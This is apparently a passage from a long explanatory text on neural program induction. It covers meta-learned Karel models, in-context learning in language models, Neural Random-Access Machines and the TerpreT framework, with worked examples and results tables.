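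The meta model works differently, because it takes the examples as part of its input:

```
plain model   output = f_θ(x)                          new θ for every task
meta model    output = g_φ(i₁, o₁, ..., i₅, o₅, x)     same φ for every task
```

Devlin and colleagues trained the model on a million tasks with six examples each. At each training step, it received five examples of a task and the input of the sixth, and had to predict the sixth output. To succeed across so many tasks, it had to learn to work out a task from five examples. The model turns each example into a list of numbers, then combines the lists by taking the largest value in each position. The result represents the task, and the model computes it without changing its weights. The induction model in *RobustFill* handles new string-editing tasks on the same principle.

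The adapted meta model starts with the trained meta model and continues training it on the new task's examples. Only a tenth of the examples in each training step come from the new task, and the rest come from other tasks, which reduces overfitting. (Some later systems for ARC puzzles also train briefly on each puzzle's own examples.)

Devlin and colleagues tested all four models on 25 new tasks, varying the number of examples available for each, and drew these recommendations:

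| Model | Data needed from other tasks | Training on the new task | Use when the new task has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | From scratch | Over 10,000 examples |
| Portfolio-adapted | At least one task with over 1,000 examples | From a related model | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
| Meta | Over 100,000 tasks with at least 5 examples each | None | 1 to 20 examples |
| Adapted meta | Same as meta | From the meta model | 20 to 100 examples |

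Microsoft reports that one of the meta models reached nearly 40% accuracy with fewer than ten examples, while the plain model scored 0%. The meta model's accuracy then stays flat as more examples become available, because it can take only five at a time and can use more only by combining its predictions from several sets of five. Adaptation does little at first but helps more as the number of examples grows.

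From about 1,000 examples onwards, the portfolio-adapted model does clearly better than the adapted meta model. Devlin and colleagues suspected that the meta model's earlier training was hurting its performance. When they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it on the new task, it matched the portfolio-adapted model. The meta model had learned to do a million tasks moderately well, but its weights were a worse starting point for mastering a single task than random ones.

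In the portfolio results, choosing from 25 earlier networks instead of having just one made little difference, but training each network on more examples helped considerably. Devlin and colleagues conclude that most of what transfers between tasks doesn't depend on the details of a task. For instance, learning how to read a grid is useful for any Karel program.

Devlin and colleagues trained the meta model on six million examples, and its accuracy fell significantly when they used only 100,000 or 10,000 tasks. Multi-task training therefore requires a lot of data, but it is finished before anyone uses the model, and the user then has to supply only a few examples.

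An accuracy of 40% is still too low for most uses, because the user would get more wrong outputs than right ones and have no program to inspect to find out why. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, where the paper appeared, called the few-example results poor and saw no clear practical use for them. A second reviewer objected that the method doesn't learn a "program" at all.

Another reviewer suggested having one network read the examples and generate the weights of a second network, which would then do the task. Each task would still have its own weights, and those weights would still be the program, but a new task would not require new training by gradient descent.

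### Learning a task from a prompt

Large language models take multi-task training much further. They learn to predict the next piece of text across a very wide range of material, and can then often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Their weights stay fixed as they do this, as in the meta model, but nobody has to build a special network or generate tasks from a particular language.

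One prompt in *MIR-Bench* (2025), a test of this ability, contains input-output examples of an unnamed function and a new input, with instructions to return only the output. This is program induction by a multi-task model. Another version of the prompt requires a written analysis first. A person can read any rule stated in the analysis, but the model might not use that rule to produce its answer.

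Since the weights don't change, whatever distinguishes one task from another must be in the activations. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama-3-8B-instruct, a language model from 2024. Their prompts contained five examples of adding the same number k, such as 3 → 10 and 20 → 27, and then a new number. The model answered correctly 87% of the time. Of its 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, three accounted for most of its performance on these additions.

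Hu and colleagues averaged the output of each of the three heads over many prompts with the same k. They then added these averages to the model's activations while it processed a prompt with a number but no examples. The model added the right k 79% of the time, so the three heads' output was enough to convey most of the task. But when they removed the information about k from these heads during ordinary five-example prompts, accuracy fell only to 43%, which suggests that other parts of the model also carry some of it.

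In each head, this information occupies six dimensions, four for the last digit of k and two for its rough size. In principle, a researcher could read k from the activations. That would show which number the model is adding but not how it adds, which still depends on the weights. Hu and colleagues also knew in advance that every task was to add a constant.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how a model combines the examples in a prompt. They extracted a vector v that represents the task, and a separate vector for each of the n examples by blocking the model's access to the others at the last step. The task vector is close to a weighted sum:

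```
v ≈ w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + ... + wₙ·vₙ
```

This resembles the way the Karel meta model combines its examples, although no one designed the language model to do it. The model also gives more attention to examples that identify the task clearly. If the task is to put verbs into the past tense, "put → put" is ambiguous because it could equally be an example of copying, whereas "go → went" rules copying out. In one past-tense test with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when Wang and colleagues kept the examples from influencing one another, and 61% when they allowed it. All the tasks in the study were simple mappings, such as from a country to its capital, so longer procedures may work differently.

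Correct answers can be misleading about what a model has learned from a prompt. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 (9B), another 2024 model much weaker than current ones, 32 examples of addition in base eight. In base eight, a column carries when its digits add up to eight or more, so 25 + 16 is 43. If no column carries, the answer looks the same as in ordinary addition, as with 60 + 16 = 76. The model got 93% of the sums without a carry right, but only about 15% of those with one. In most cases it was doing ordinary addition, so a test with only sums that don't carry would have wrongly suggested that it had learned base eight.

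As with the Neural GPU's long carries, people could find this fault only because they already knew the correct rule. The model needed no retraining for the task, but its procedure was still hidden. Training one model on many tasks therefore answers Parisotto and colleagues' objections about the amount of training required, but not their objection about interpretability.

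## Neural Random-Access Machines: reading a circuit out of a trained network

A Neural GPU adds two numbers using only its learned weights, so people can't see how it adds. Kurach and colleagues' Neural Random-Access Machine computes mostly with 14 fixed operations, such as addition and comparison, and its network learns only how to connect them. People can draw the connections as a circuit, and for some tasks they can tell from the circuit what the machine will do with a list of any length.

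The machine has a few registers, each holding one whole number, and a memory of M numbered cells. All numbers lie between 0 and M − 1, so any number can also serve as a pointer, the address of a memory cell. Ordinary programs often follow pointers. In a linked list, for example, each item is stored with the address of the next, so the items can be scattered around the memory.

### One step of the machine

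Kurach and colleagues call the 14 operations modules. Each takes two inputs, a and b, though some ignore one or both:

| Module | Result |
|---|---|
| READ | the number in cell a |
| ZERO, ONE, TWO | always 0, 1 or 2 |
| INC, DEC | a + 1, a − 1 |
| ADD, SUB | a + b, a − b |
| LESS-THAN, LESS-OR-EQUAL, EQUAL | 1 if true, 0 if false |
| MIN, MAX | the smaller or the larger input |
| WRITE | puts b into cell a |

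Results that pass the end of the range wrap round, so (M − 1) + 1 is 0. All the modules run at every step in a fixed order, with READ first and WRITE last. (In some experiments the whole sequence ran several times per step.) A step goes as follows:

1. The controller receives one number from each register, the probability that the register holds zero.
2. For each module, the controller selects two inputs from the registers and the outputs of earlier modules.
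3. The modules run.
4. The controller selects a new value for each register from the old registers and the module outputs, and all the registers change at once.
5. The controller gives a probability of stopping.

Kurach and colleagues gave the controller only the probability that each register holds zero, for two reasons. If it received the registers' full contents, it would need more weights for a larger memory, so a trained controller would work with only one memory size. It might also learn to solve the task by itself instead of using the modules. The probability of zero is still enough for the controller to act on a comparison, because a comparison always returns 0 or 1.

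During training, every register and memory cell holds a soft value, a list of M probabilities. The controller's selections are soft too. It gives each possible source a proportion, and the module receives the blend:

```
input 1 of module i = Σⱼ softmax(aᵢ)[j] · v[j]
input 2 of module i = Σⱼ softmax(bᵢ)[j] · v[j]
new register i      = Σⱼ softmax(cᵢ)[j] · u[j]
```

Here v lists the registers and the outputs of the modules before module i, and u lists the registers and all the module outputs. The controller produces new aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ at each step.

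### Arithmetic on soft values

A module such as ADD works on whole numbers, so it needs a rule for adding two probability distributions. Let m be any module and let A and B be its soft inputs. The probability that the result is c is:

```
P(m(A, B) = c) = Σ P(A = a) · P(B = b)
                 over all pairs a, b for which m(a, b) = c
```

Suppose that M is 4. A is 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, while B is 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. ADD then has four cases to consider:

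| a | b | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0, because 4 wraps round |

The result is 2 with probability 0.72, 3 with probability 0.26 and 0 with probability 0.02. If both inputs were certain, the rule would give ordinary addition. The result varies smoothly with the input probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust the wiring.

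The rule multiplies the two probabilities as if A and B were independent, even when they aren't. If a register holds 0 or 1 with equal probability and the circuit adds the register to itself, the sum should be 0 or 2, but the rule gives 1 with probability one half. Gaunt and colleagues, who generalized the method for TerpreT, note that it loses such correlations. A soft machine can therefore produce results that the same circuit could never produce with definite numbers.

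READ and WRITE use a soft pointer much as the heads of a Neural Turing Machine use their weights, except that WRITE has no separate erase signal. It replaces a share of each cell's old contents equal to the pointer's probability for that cell. Unlike a Neural Turing Machine, a Neural Random-Access Machine cannot search its memory for a cell with particular contents. Kurach and colleagues deliberately left search out because it slows memory access.

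The input starts in the memory, and the machine has to leave its output there. If f(t) is the controller's probability of stopping at step t, given that it has not stopped before, the overall probability of stopping at exactly that step is:

```
p(t) = f(t) · (1 − f(1)) · (1 − f(2)) · ... · (1 − f(t − 1))
```

With f(1) = 0.1 and f(2) = 0.5, for instance, p(1) is 0.1 and p(2) is 0.45. The machine has to stop at the last permitted step, which takes all the remaining probability. Training minimizes an average over the possible stopping times:

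```
loss = − Σₜ p(t) · Σᵢ log P(cell i is correct after step t)
```

The inner sum covers only the cells that should contain the output. The examples don't specify which modules to use or in what order.

### Discretization and the lookup table

Kurach and colleagues expected trained machines to settle on nearly definite values, because uncertainty in the middle of a computation would probably spread to the output and increase the loss. They tested this by discretizing the trained machines, so that each selection had one source and each register and memory cell held one whole number. A discretized machine also runs much faster, because a soft READ combines M cells with M probabilities each, while an ordinary READ fetches one number.

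Discretization turns the wiring into an ordinary circuit, but a neural network, the controller, still selects the circuit at each step. For the controller, Kurach and colleagues used either a feedforward network, whose output depends only on its current input, or an LSTM, which also carries a hidden state from step to step.

After discretization, the feedforward controller's only input is whether each register is zero. With R registers there are 2ᴿ possible inputs, which is 16 for four registers and about a million for 20. Running the controller once on each input produces a table of circuits that can replace the network. Kurach and colleagues proposed this for speed, for machines with up to about 20 registers. The table is also a complete program, since it gives the circuit to run for every possible input. An LSTM controller has no such table, because its hidden state can make it produce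 different circuits for the same register values.

### The Copy circuit

The paper's main example is a small machine with a feedforward controller, four registers and 12 memory cells. Its task is to copy a list. The memory begins like this:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

The 6 in cell 0 is a pointer to the destination, so the machine has to copy the five numbers in cells 1 to 5 to cells 6 to 10. All the registers start at zero. The first step uses a circuit of its own, which sets r2 to 5 (one less than the pointer) and r4 to 1. Every later step uses the same circuit. Written as code, it does this:

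```
memory[r4 + r2] = memory[r4]
new r4 = min(r3 + 1, r2)
new r3 = r4
```

The register r2 never changes and holds the distance between the original list and its copy. The registers r3 and r4 move the pointer along the list, and r1 has no role. Kurach and colleagues printed the registers at every step:

| Step | r2 | r3 | r4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | copies cell 1 to cell 6 |
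| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | does the same again |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | copies cell 2 to cell 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | does the same again |
| ... | | | | |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | copies cell 5 to cell 10 |
| 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 | does the same again |

The machine writes each number twice because r3 and r4 each take their next value from the other, so the pointer advances only every second step. A programmer would not write it this way, but the repeated writes are harmless.

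This solution works for lists of any length. A list of n numbers fills cells 1 to n, and in this task the copy always starts in the next cell, n + 1, so r2 is n. The controller receives only three patterns of zeros. All four registers are zero at step 1, r1 and r3 are zero at step 2, and only r1 is zero from step 3 onwards. A feedforward controller always gives the same circuit for the same pattern, so a run on five numbers contains every circuit that a run on 5,000 would use. The pointer reaches the last number at step 2n. After that, MIN stops it from going further, and the machine only rewrites the last number.

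A reader can also use the circuit to predict what the machine will do with inputs that never appeared in training. If the pointer in cell 0 were 9 instead of 6, r2 would be 8. A machine with enough memory and time would then copy cells 1 to 8, including three that aren't part of the list. If the pointer were 4, r2 would be 3, and the machine would copy only the first three numbers and overwrite the last two. A person can work out these failures with pencil and paper, whereas Price and colleagues had to train and test many Neural GPUs to find out how those models fail.

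Some correct circuits are harder to follow. In the paper's example of swapping two numbers, the machine exchanges the 5 in cell 4 with the 12 in cell 13. It copies the 5 into cell 0, then the 12 into cell 4, then the 5 from cell 0 into cell 13. Programmers often swap two values this way, through a temporary location. But the circuit behind the third step has about a dozen modules, including four comparisons, and working out what each one contributes takes much more effort than following the trace.

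### Results on ten tasks

Kurach and colleagues trained a separate machine for each of ten tasks. The lengths in this table are the longest lists (or, for WalkBST, the largest trees) used in training:

| Task | What the machine has to do | Length in training | Longer inputs | Discretized version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | fetch item k of a list | 20 | perfect | same outputs |
| Increment | add 1 to every item | 15 | perfect | same outputs |
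| Copy | copy a list | 15 | perfect | same outputs |
| Reverse | copy a list backwards | 15 | perfect | same outputs |
| Swap | exchange two items | 20 | perfect | same outputs |
| Permutation | reorder a list as instructed | 6 | almost perfect | same outputs |
| ListK | find item k of a linked list | 10 | strong | at least 70% errors |
| ListSearch | find a value in a linked list | 6 | weak | at least 70% errors |
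| Merge | merge two sorted lists | 10 in total | weak | at least 70% errors |
| WalkBST | follow a path down a tree | 10 | strong | at least 70% errors |

"Perfect" means no errors on lengths up to 50, the limit set by the computer's memory. The soft machines also learned the harder tasks well, with a training error of zero on the first eight tasks, 1% on Merge and 0.3% on WalkBST.

The two linked-list tasks are hard because the items are in random places, so the machine has to follow the pointers. For ListSearch, Kurach and colleagues filled the unused cells with meaningless values so that the machine couldn't succeed by scanning the whole memory. They thought a Neural Turing Machine was unlikely to solve such tasks because it has no natural way to store a pointer to a fixed location.

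The last four rows show the main weakness of the method as a source of readable programs. The soft ListK machine made no errors in training and did well on lists at least twice as long, but its discretized version was wrong at least 70% of the time. A circuit drawn from that version would show a program that doesn't do the task. Kurach and colleagues suggested penalizing uncertain values late in training, which might produce machines that work better after discretization.

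They don't explain why these four machines failed, but a related experiment suggests one possible reason. In *Adaptive Neural Compilation*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) translated ordinary programs into the weights of a similar machine, then trained it to finish in fewer steps on a narrow range of inputs. The best program they could write for adding 1 to every item of a list took 34 steps on average, while the trained machine took 16. It had learned to spread a write over several memory cells at once, which is possible only with soft values. Its confidence in the output was only 0.9, and no ordinary program recovered from its weights could be as fast. The four failed machines may have learned something similar, but nobody examined them for it.

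### The cost of finding a solution

Training these machines was unreliable. A run with 14 modules and 20 steps chains a few hundred operations, and the gradients sometimes grew too large for the computer to represent. Kurach and colleagues limited the size of the gradients, started with short inputs and rewarded uncertainty early in training to keep the machine from settling on a solution too soon. The first five tasks needed little tuning, but the other five needed a wide search for good hyperparameters, and often only about one attempt in 100 reached a low error. With most settings, the machine never got past the easiest examples, where its error stayed between 50% and 70%. Even in a good run, the error could jump from a few per cent to 70% in a single pass through the training data.

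Good settings were not enough either. With the best ones they found, only about 11% of random starting points led to a machine without errors, and without random noise in the gradients only about 1% did. These figures closely match an experiment on ListK by Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, which includes Kurach and Sutskever among its authors. At training step t, they added random noise to the gradient, with a variance that shrinks over time:

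```
variance = 0.3 / (1 + t)^0.55
```

They took the three best settings from a large search and tried each from the same 100 starting points. These are the percentages of runs that reached perfect accuracy:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.3 |
| With noise | 5 | 22 | 7 | 11.3 |

Since each task needs its own machine, anyone with a new task has to face these odds again. And ListK is one of the tasks on which discretization fails, so even a successful run doesn't yield a working program that people can read. (Training may still have been easier than in TerpreT, which Gaunt and colleagues tentatively put down to the machine running every module at every step and to the freedom of a neural controller.)

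This is a lot of effort for tasks that a programmer can solve in a few lines. Kurach and colleagues respond in an *ERCIM News* article that a design able to learn sophisticated algorithms should also be able to learn solutions to problems that have no known algorithm. A readable circuit would be especially valuable for those problems, because people would have no known solution to compare it with. But at that point they had verified solutions at every length only for Copy and Increment, two of the simplest tasks.

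### Disagreement over whether the machine produces a program

Parisotto and colleagues count the machine among the methods that learn interpretable programs, but a few sentences earlier they group it with neural designs whose results are hard to interpret or verify. Gaunt and colleagues say that the procedure stays hidden in the controller and that the machine lacks explicit control flow, the part of a program that determines which instruction comes next. Bunel and colleagues, discussing this machine together with similar designs, say that a learned model is too complex for anyone to recover the underlying algorithm and turn it into a regular program.

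Two facts about a particular machine settle most of this, namely whether it still works after discretization and which kind of controller it has:

| | Feedforward controller | LSTM controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Works after discretization** | a complete program, in the form of a table of circuits | a readable circuit at each step, with a hidden rule for choosing it |
| **Fails after discretization** | a readable program that gives wrong answers | a hidden procedure |

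The Copy machine belongs in the top left, and the objections of Gaunt, Bunel and their colleagues are too strong in its case. Once someone has made the table, the control flow is explicit. The machine runs the first circuit if all the registers are zero and the second otherwise. The table also has rows for patterns of zeros that never arise in this task. Gaunt and colleagues themselves observe that correctly trained machines usually run one sequence of operations at the first step and then repeat another until the end, as a program sets up a loop and then runs its body.

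Their description is accurate for an LSTM controller. Even if an observer recorded the same circuit at every step of a 20-step run, the hidden state might still produce a different one at step 60. Neelakantan and colleagues describe the controller in their ListK experiment as an LSTM. That and the poor results of discretization on the task put ListK in the bottom right, where Parisotto and colleagues' word "interpretable" doesn't fit.

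Bunel and colleagues chose a simpler controller so that people could read its weights as a program. Its only input is a line number, and each row of its weights specifies the instruction for one line. If every row puts all its weight on a single choice, the weights read line by line as assembly code, a plain list of machine instructions. A recurrent controller could give different instructions for the same line number, so its weights would not correspond to lines of code.

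They distinguish three levels of interpretability. At the first, every choice is definite and the weights are the program. At the second, only the jumps between lines are soft, and people can recover an exact program by writing the possible cases as if statements. At the third, other operations are soft too, and no recovered program is as efficient as the trained machine. All their learned programs for Access and Swap were at the first level. Some ListK programs were also at the first level and worked for any k, while others were at the second and worked only for the values of k in the training data. The fast program for adding 1 to every item was the only one at the third level.

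These machines had a large advantage over those of Kurach and colleagues because each began as a correct program that a person had written. When the programs were more complex, training could find only solutions close to that starting point. It also often left useless instructions in place. Kurach and colleagues started from random weights, so their Copy circuit is stronger evidence that gradient descent can find a readable procedure from input-output examples alone.

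## TerpreT: program text as trainable parameters

To read a Neural Random-Access Machine, a person has to round off its choices and then tabulate what its controller does. TerpreT, by Gaunt and colleagues, has no controller. Training adjusts only the program's text, such as which instruction is on each line and which registers it uses. Once training has fixed these choices, the result is source code.

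Gaunt and colleagues want source code because people can inspect, debug and change it, and because programming languages make it easy to express the procedures that people usually want. Tarlow, one of the TerpreT researchers, illustrates the second reason with addition in the talk *In Search of Strong Generalization*. A short program can add two numbers of any length, and a programmer would have to add code to make it fail beyond 20 digits. Neural GPUs have no such bias toward the general rule, which is why most of them failed on long carries.

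### The program, the interpreter and the search

The smallest example in the TerpreT paper is an automaton that fills in a tape of five cells, each holding 0 or 1. The user supplies the first two cells, and a rule table determines every later cell from the two before it. Slightly simplified, the model is:

```
ruleTable = Param(2)[2, 2]
tape      = Var(2)[5]

for t in 1, 2, 3:
    tape[t+1] = ruleTable[tape[t−1], tape[t]]
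```

Param marks the unknown program. Here it is a rule table of four entries with two possible values each, so there are 16 possible programs. Var marks the values that the program works on as it runs. The loop is the interpreter, which never changes and determines what any rule table does to any tape.

An input-output example sets the first two cells and the last one. Suppose the tape starts with 1, 0 and ends with 1. Eight of the 16 tables fit this example, including one that copies the cell two places back and produces 1 0 1 0 1. Further examples would rule out some of the others.

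Nothing in this model depends on how anyone searches for the table, so researchers can compare several search methods on exactly the same problem.

For gradient descent, TerpreT turns each entry of the table into a soft value and runs the interpreter on probabilities, using the same arithmetic as a Neural Random-Access Machine. Let q(x, y) be the probability that the entry for x and y is 1. For a tape that starts with 1, 0:

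```
P(tape[2] = 1) = q(1, 0)
P(tape[3] = 1) = P(tape[2] = 0) · q(0, 0) + P(tape[2] = 1) · q(0, 1)
P(tape[4] = 1) = Σ P(tape[2] = x) · P(tape[3] = y) · q(x, y)
                 over all x and y
loss           = − log P(tape[4] = 1)
```

An interpreter that runs on soft values in this way is called a differentiable interpreter. The loss changes smoothly with every entry in the table, so gradient descent can adjust the program.

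### Four machines and four ways to search

Gaunt and colleagues wrote TerpreT models of four machines, each with its own kind of program:

| Machine | What the search has to find | Possible programs in the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | what to write, where to move and which state to enter, for every state and symbol | 10⁴ to 10⁹ |
| Boolean circuit | the type, two input wires and output wire of every gate | 10¹⁰ to 10²² |
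| Basic Block | one instruction for every block, a register to test afterwards, and the block to run next in either case | 10¹⁴ to 10³³ |
| Assembly | an instruction or a jump for every line | 10¹³ to 10²⁹ |

The Basic Block and Assembly models can express the same programs. In the Basic Block model, every instruction ends with a choice of where to go next, while the Assembly model continues to the next line unless it reaches a jump.

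TerpreT can pass each model to any of four search methods, which the paper calls back-ends. One is gradient descent. Another turns the interpreter into a set of linear equations and inequalities over the same probabilities, and requires every probability in the program to be exactly 0 or 1. The result is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. Dropping the 0-or-1 requirement makes the problem easier, but the answer may then contain fractions, which don't correspond to any program.

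The other two back-ends come from research on programming languages. Z3 is a constraint solver. For the automaton, it receives conditions like these:

```
tape[2] = ruleTable[1, 0]
tape[3] = ruleTable[0, tape[2]]
tape[4] = ruleTable[tape[2], tape[3]]
tape[4] = 1
```

Any values that satisfy all four conditions give a rule table that fits the example, and each entry is definitely 0 or 1.

Solar-Lezama's Sketch system fills holes in a partly written program. For example, if h · x must equal x + x + x for every x, Sketch fills the hole h with 3. It looks for a value that works on a few inputs, then searches for an input where that value fails. If it finds one, it adds that input to its list and tries again. In a TerpreT model, the interpreter is the written part and the unknown program is the hole.

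### From probabilities to source code

During training by gradient descent, a line of assembly code is a set of probability distributions, one for the instruction and one for each register it uses. Discretization turns these distributions into a line of code. Bunel and colleagues print one of their learned programs with these probabilities. On its third line, the instruction is ADD with probability 0.99, the inputs are R1 (0.99) and R2 (1), and the output goes to R1 (1), so the line reads R1 = R1 + R2.

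A choice can stay undecided without affecting the result. On the line before, the second input has a probability of only 0.5, but the instruction is READ, which ignores its second input. Similarly, in the automaton, if the table produces 1 0 1 0 1, the run uses only two of the four entries, so the loss is zero whatever the other two contain, and any way of rounding them fits the example.

When an undecided choice does affect the result, the text can be misleading. In an example from Bunel and colleagues, an instruction is half a jump and half an ordinary operation, so the machine ends up half on one line and half on another. Each line has a score for every register it might read, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

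| | R1 | R2 | R3 | Register chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line | 20 | 5 | −20 | R1 |
| Second line | −20 | 5 | 20 | R3 |
| Half on each | 0 | 5 | 0 | R2, with probability 0.99 |

Someone who reads the two lines will expect the machine to use R1 or R3, but it uses R2. Because only the jump is soft, a person could still recover an equivalent program, though it would have more lines than the original.

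Gradient descent can also stop at a mixture that doesn't solve the task. Gaunt and colleagues show a run on a tiny circuit that ended with the weight split equally between two wires for one input of a gate. Rounding would have to pick a wire arbitrarily, and neither is guaranteed to work. They call such results uninterpretable. The difficulty of training therefore limits readability, since a run that gets stuck leaves no program to read.

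### How gradient descent gets stuck

To find out why this happens, Gaunt and colleagues devised a puzzle called the parity chain, which is trivial for people. Several unknown bits form a ring. The first bit is 0 and every bit equals its neighbours, so all the bits must be 0, however long the ring is. The other three back-ends solve the puzzle easily.

Let p be the probability that a certain bit is 1, and let l and r be the same probabilities for its left and right neighbours. Gradient descent tries to make every pair of neighbours agree. Up to a positive constant, the direction in which it pushes the bit is:

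```
agree(l, p) = l·p + (1 − l)·(1 − p)

push = p·(1 − p) · [ (2l − 1) / agree(l, p)  +  (2r − 1) / agree(p, r) ]
```

Suppose the left neighbour is 0, the right neighbour is 1 and the bit between them is at 0.5. Both pairs agree with probability 0.5, so the bracket is −1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = −2 + 2 = 0. The bit doesn't move, because the left neighbour pulls it towards 0 as hard as the right neighbour pulls it towards 1. A bit that is already at 0 or 1 doesn't move either, because p·(1 − p) is then zero.

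A chain of eight bits can therefore get stuck like this:

```
0   0   0.5   1   1   0.5   0   0
```

Raising or lowering one of the 0.5s helps one pair and hurts another by more. Lowering one of the 1s slightly makes it differ from the other 1. Only a large change to several bits at once would escape this point, and gradient descent doesn't make such changes. Rounding doesn't help, because the two 1s remain.

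The gradient is zero at any point where every second bit is set to 0 or 1, in any pattern, and each bit in between has the same value as its neighbours if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. Gaunt and colleagues count at least 2^((K−1)/2) such points for a chain of K bits, which is more than 10¹⁹ for K = 128.

A zero gradient doesn't prove that training will stop there, since some of these points are unstable. Gaunt and colleagues therefore ran the experiment. These are the percentages of runs that found the right answer:

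| Length of chain | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100 | 53 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With extra techniques, best settings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| With extra techniques, all settings | 84 | 42 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Kurach and colleagues had also used the extra techniques, such as adding noise to the gradients. Gaunt and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings with ten runs each. They call the 80% at length 64 an anomaly, because nearly all the runs of one combination happened to follow the same successful path. None of the combinations worked at length 128.

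Ordinary programs also contain choices that have to agree. For example, a line that uses a result has to read the register where an earlier line stored it. Partway through training, two parts of a program could choose different registers and then keep each other from changing, as the 0s and 1s do in the chain.

### Twelve tasks for four back-ends

The main experiment compares the back-ends on three tasks for each machine. The two linear-programming and constraint-solving back-ends and Sketch each had one attempt of up to four hours per task, with no tuning. Gradient descent had far more help. Gaunt and colleagues tried 120 combinations of settings and 20 random starting points for each, which makes 2,400 runs per task. (They used fewer for the two linked-list tasks, ListK, because the runs were so slow.)

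The table shows the percentage of gradient descent runs that succeeded and the time in seconds that the other methods took. A dash means the method found no program.

| Task | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Integer linear program | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Turing machine** | | | | | |
| Invert every bit | 100% | 51% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Put a zero in front | 100% | 37% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
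| Subtract 1 in binary | 25% | 2% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| **Boolean circuit** | | | | | |
| Swap two bits if a third is 1 | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Full adder | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Add two 2-bit numbers | – | – | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
| **Basic Block** | | | | | |
| Access | 50% | 1.1% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Decrement | 5% | 0.04% | – | – | 559 |
| ListK | – | – | – | – | 5,493 |
| **Assembly** | | | | | |
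| Access | 90% | 16% | 3.6 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Decrement | – | – | – | – | 69 |
| ListK | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Access fetches one item from a list, Decrement subtracts 1 from every item, and ListK finds an item in a linked list. Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and the integer linear program each solved eight, and gradient descent solved six.

Gradient descent found a program for Decrement on the Basic Block machine, where two of the other methods ran out of time, but only one of its 2,400 runs succeeded. Each run made 2,000 passes through the training data, and a thousand passes took 812 seconds. Doing all the runs one after another would therefore take about 45 days, whereas Sketch took just over nine minutes.

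The Boolean circuits are the most surprising failure, because their programs have no loops or jumps. Some runs were still improving when they ended, so Gaunt and colleagues repeated the search on two of the tasks with five times as much training. One run in 2,400 then solved the swapping task, and three in 2,400 solved the full adder. Even the original, shorter runs each took 35 to 80 times as long as Z3 needed to solve the task.

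The choice of language also greatly affected synthesis time. Sketch took an hour and a half to find a ListK program for the Basic Block machine and 17 seconds for the Assembly machine, although both can express the same programs. The Assembly language makes straight-line sequences of instructions easier to write, and most useful programs contain them.

A thirteenth task, Merge, was to find a program that combines two sorted lists into one. No back-end found a solution from five examples in 40 hours. The Assembly language that Gaunt and colleagues allowed has about 10¹⁰³ possible programs, and a run takes 69 steps.

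All four back-ends produce the same kind of program text from the same TerpreT model. The readability therefore comes from the language the program must be written in and doesn't require gradient descent, which was also the least reliable of the four back-ends on these tasks.

Gaunt and colleagues still considered gradient descent promising for problems in which a program must process images or other data that constraint solvers handle badly. Tarlow's talk describes an extension, Neural TerpreT, in which a program can call a neural network like an ordinary function, and the system learns the program and the network together. In one set of tasks, it received a picture of four handwritten digits and the sum of two of them, such as the top two. It had to learn both to recognize digits and to add the right ones, without labels for individual digits. It got 86% or 87% of these sums right.

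A harder task, evaluating a line of handwritten arithmetic, required a program with a loop. Training found a correct program from only 2 of 100 random starting points. Once rounded to definite instructions, a correct program worked on longer lines than those in training. Its accuracy on a line of N digits was about 0.95ᴺ, or 74% for six digits, because the network recognized each digit correctly about 95% of the time. A person reading the program can see that any mistake must come from misreading a symbol, but not why the network misread it. Tarlow names the many local optima, points where training gets stuck, as the main limitation.

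### Spare gates and unused code

Allowing a program more parts can make it easier for gradient descent to find a solution. To build a NAND gate (which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1) from two simpler gates and two wires, training has to adjust 14 independent numbers, and 36 of 100 random starts succeeded. With a third gate and a third wire, there are 30 numbers to adjust, but 60 of 100 starts succeeded. Gaunt and colleagues suggest that a larger space has fewer local minima where training gets stuck, because many of those in the smaller space become saddle points, where the gradient is small but a way down still exists.

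They saw the same effect in the full adder, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry from the column before. It needs at least five gates and four wires. One such program, with the carry in r1 and the two bits in r2 and r3, is:

```
r4 = r2 XOR r3
r2 = r2 AND r3
r3 = r4 AND r1
r1 = r4 XOR r1       the sum
r2 = r2 OR r3        the new carry
```

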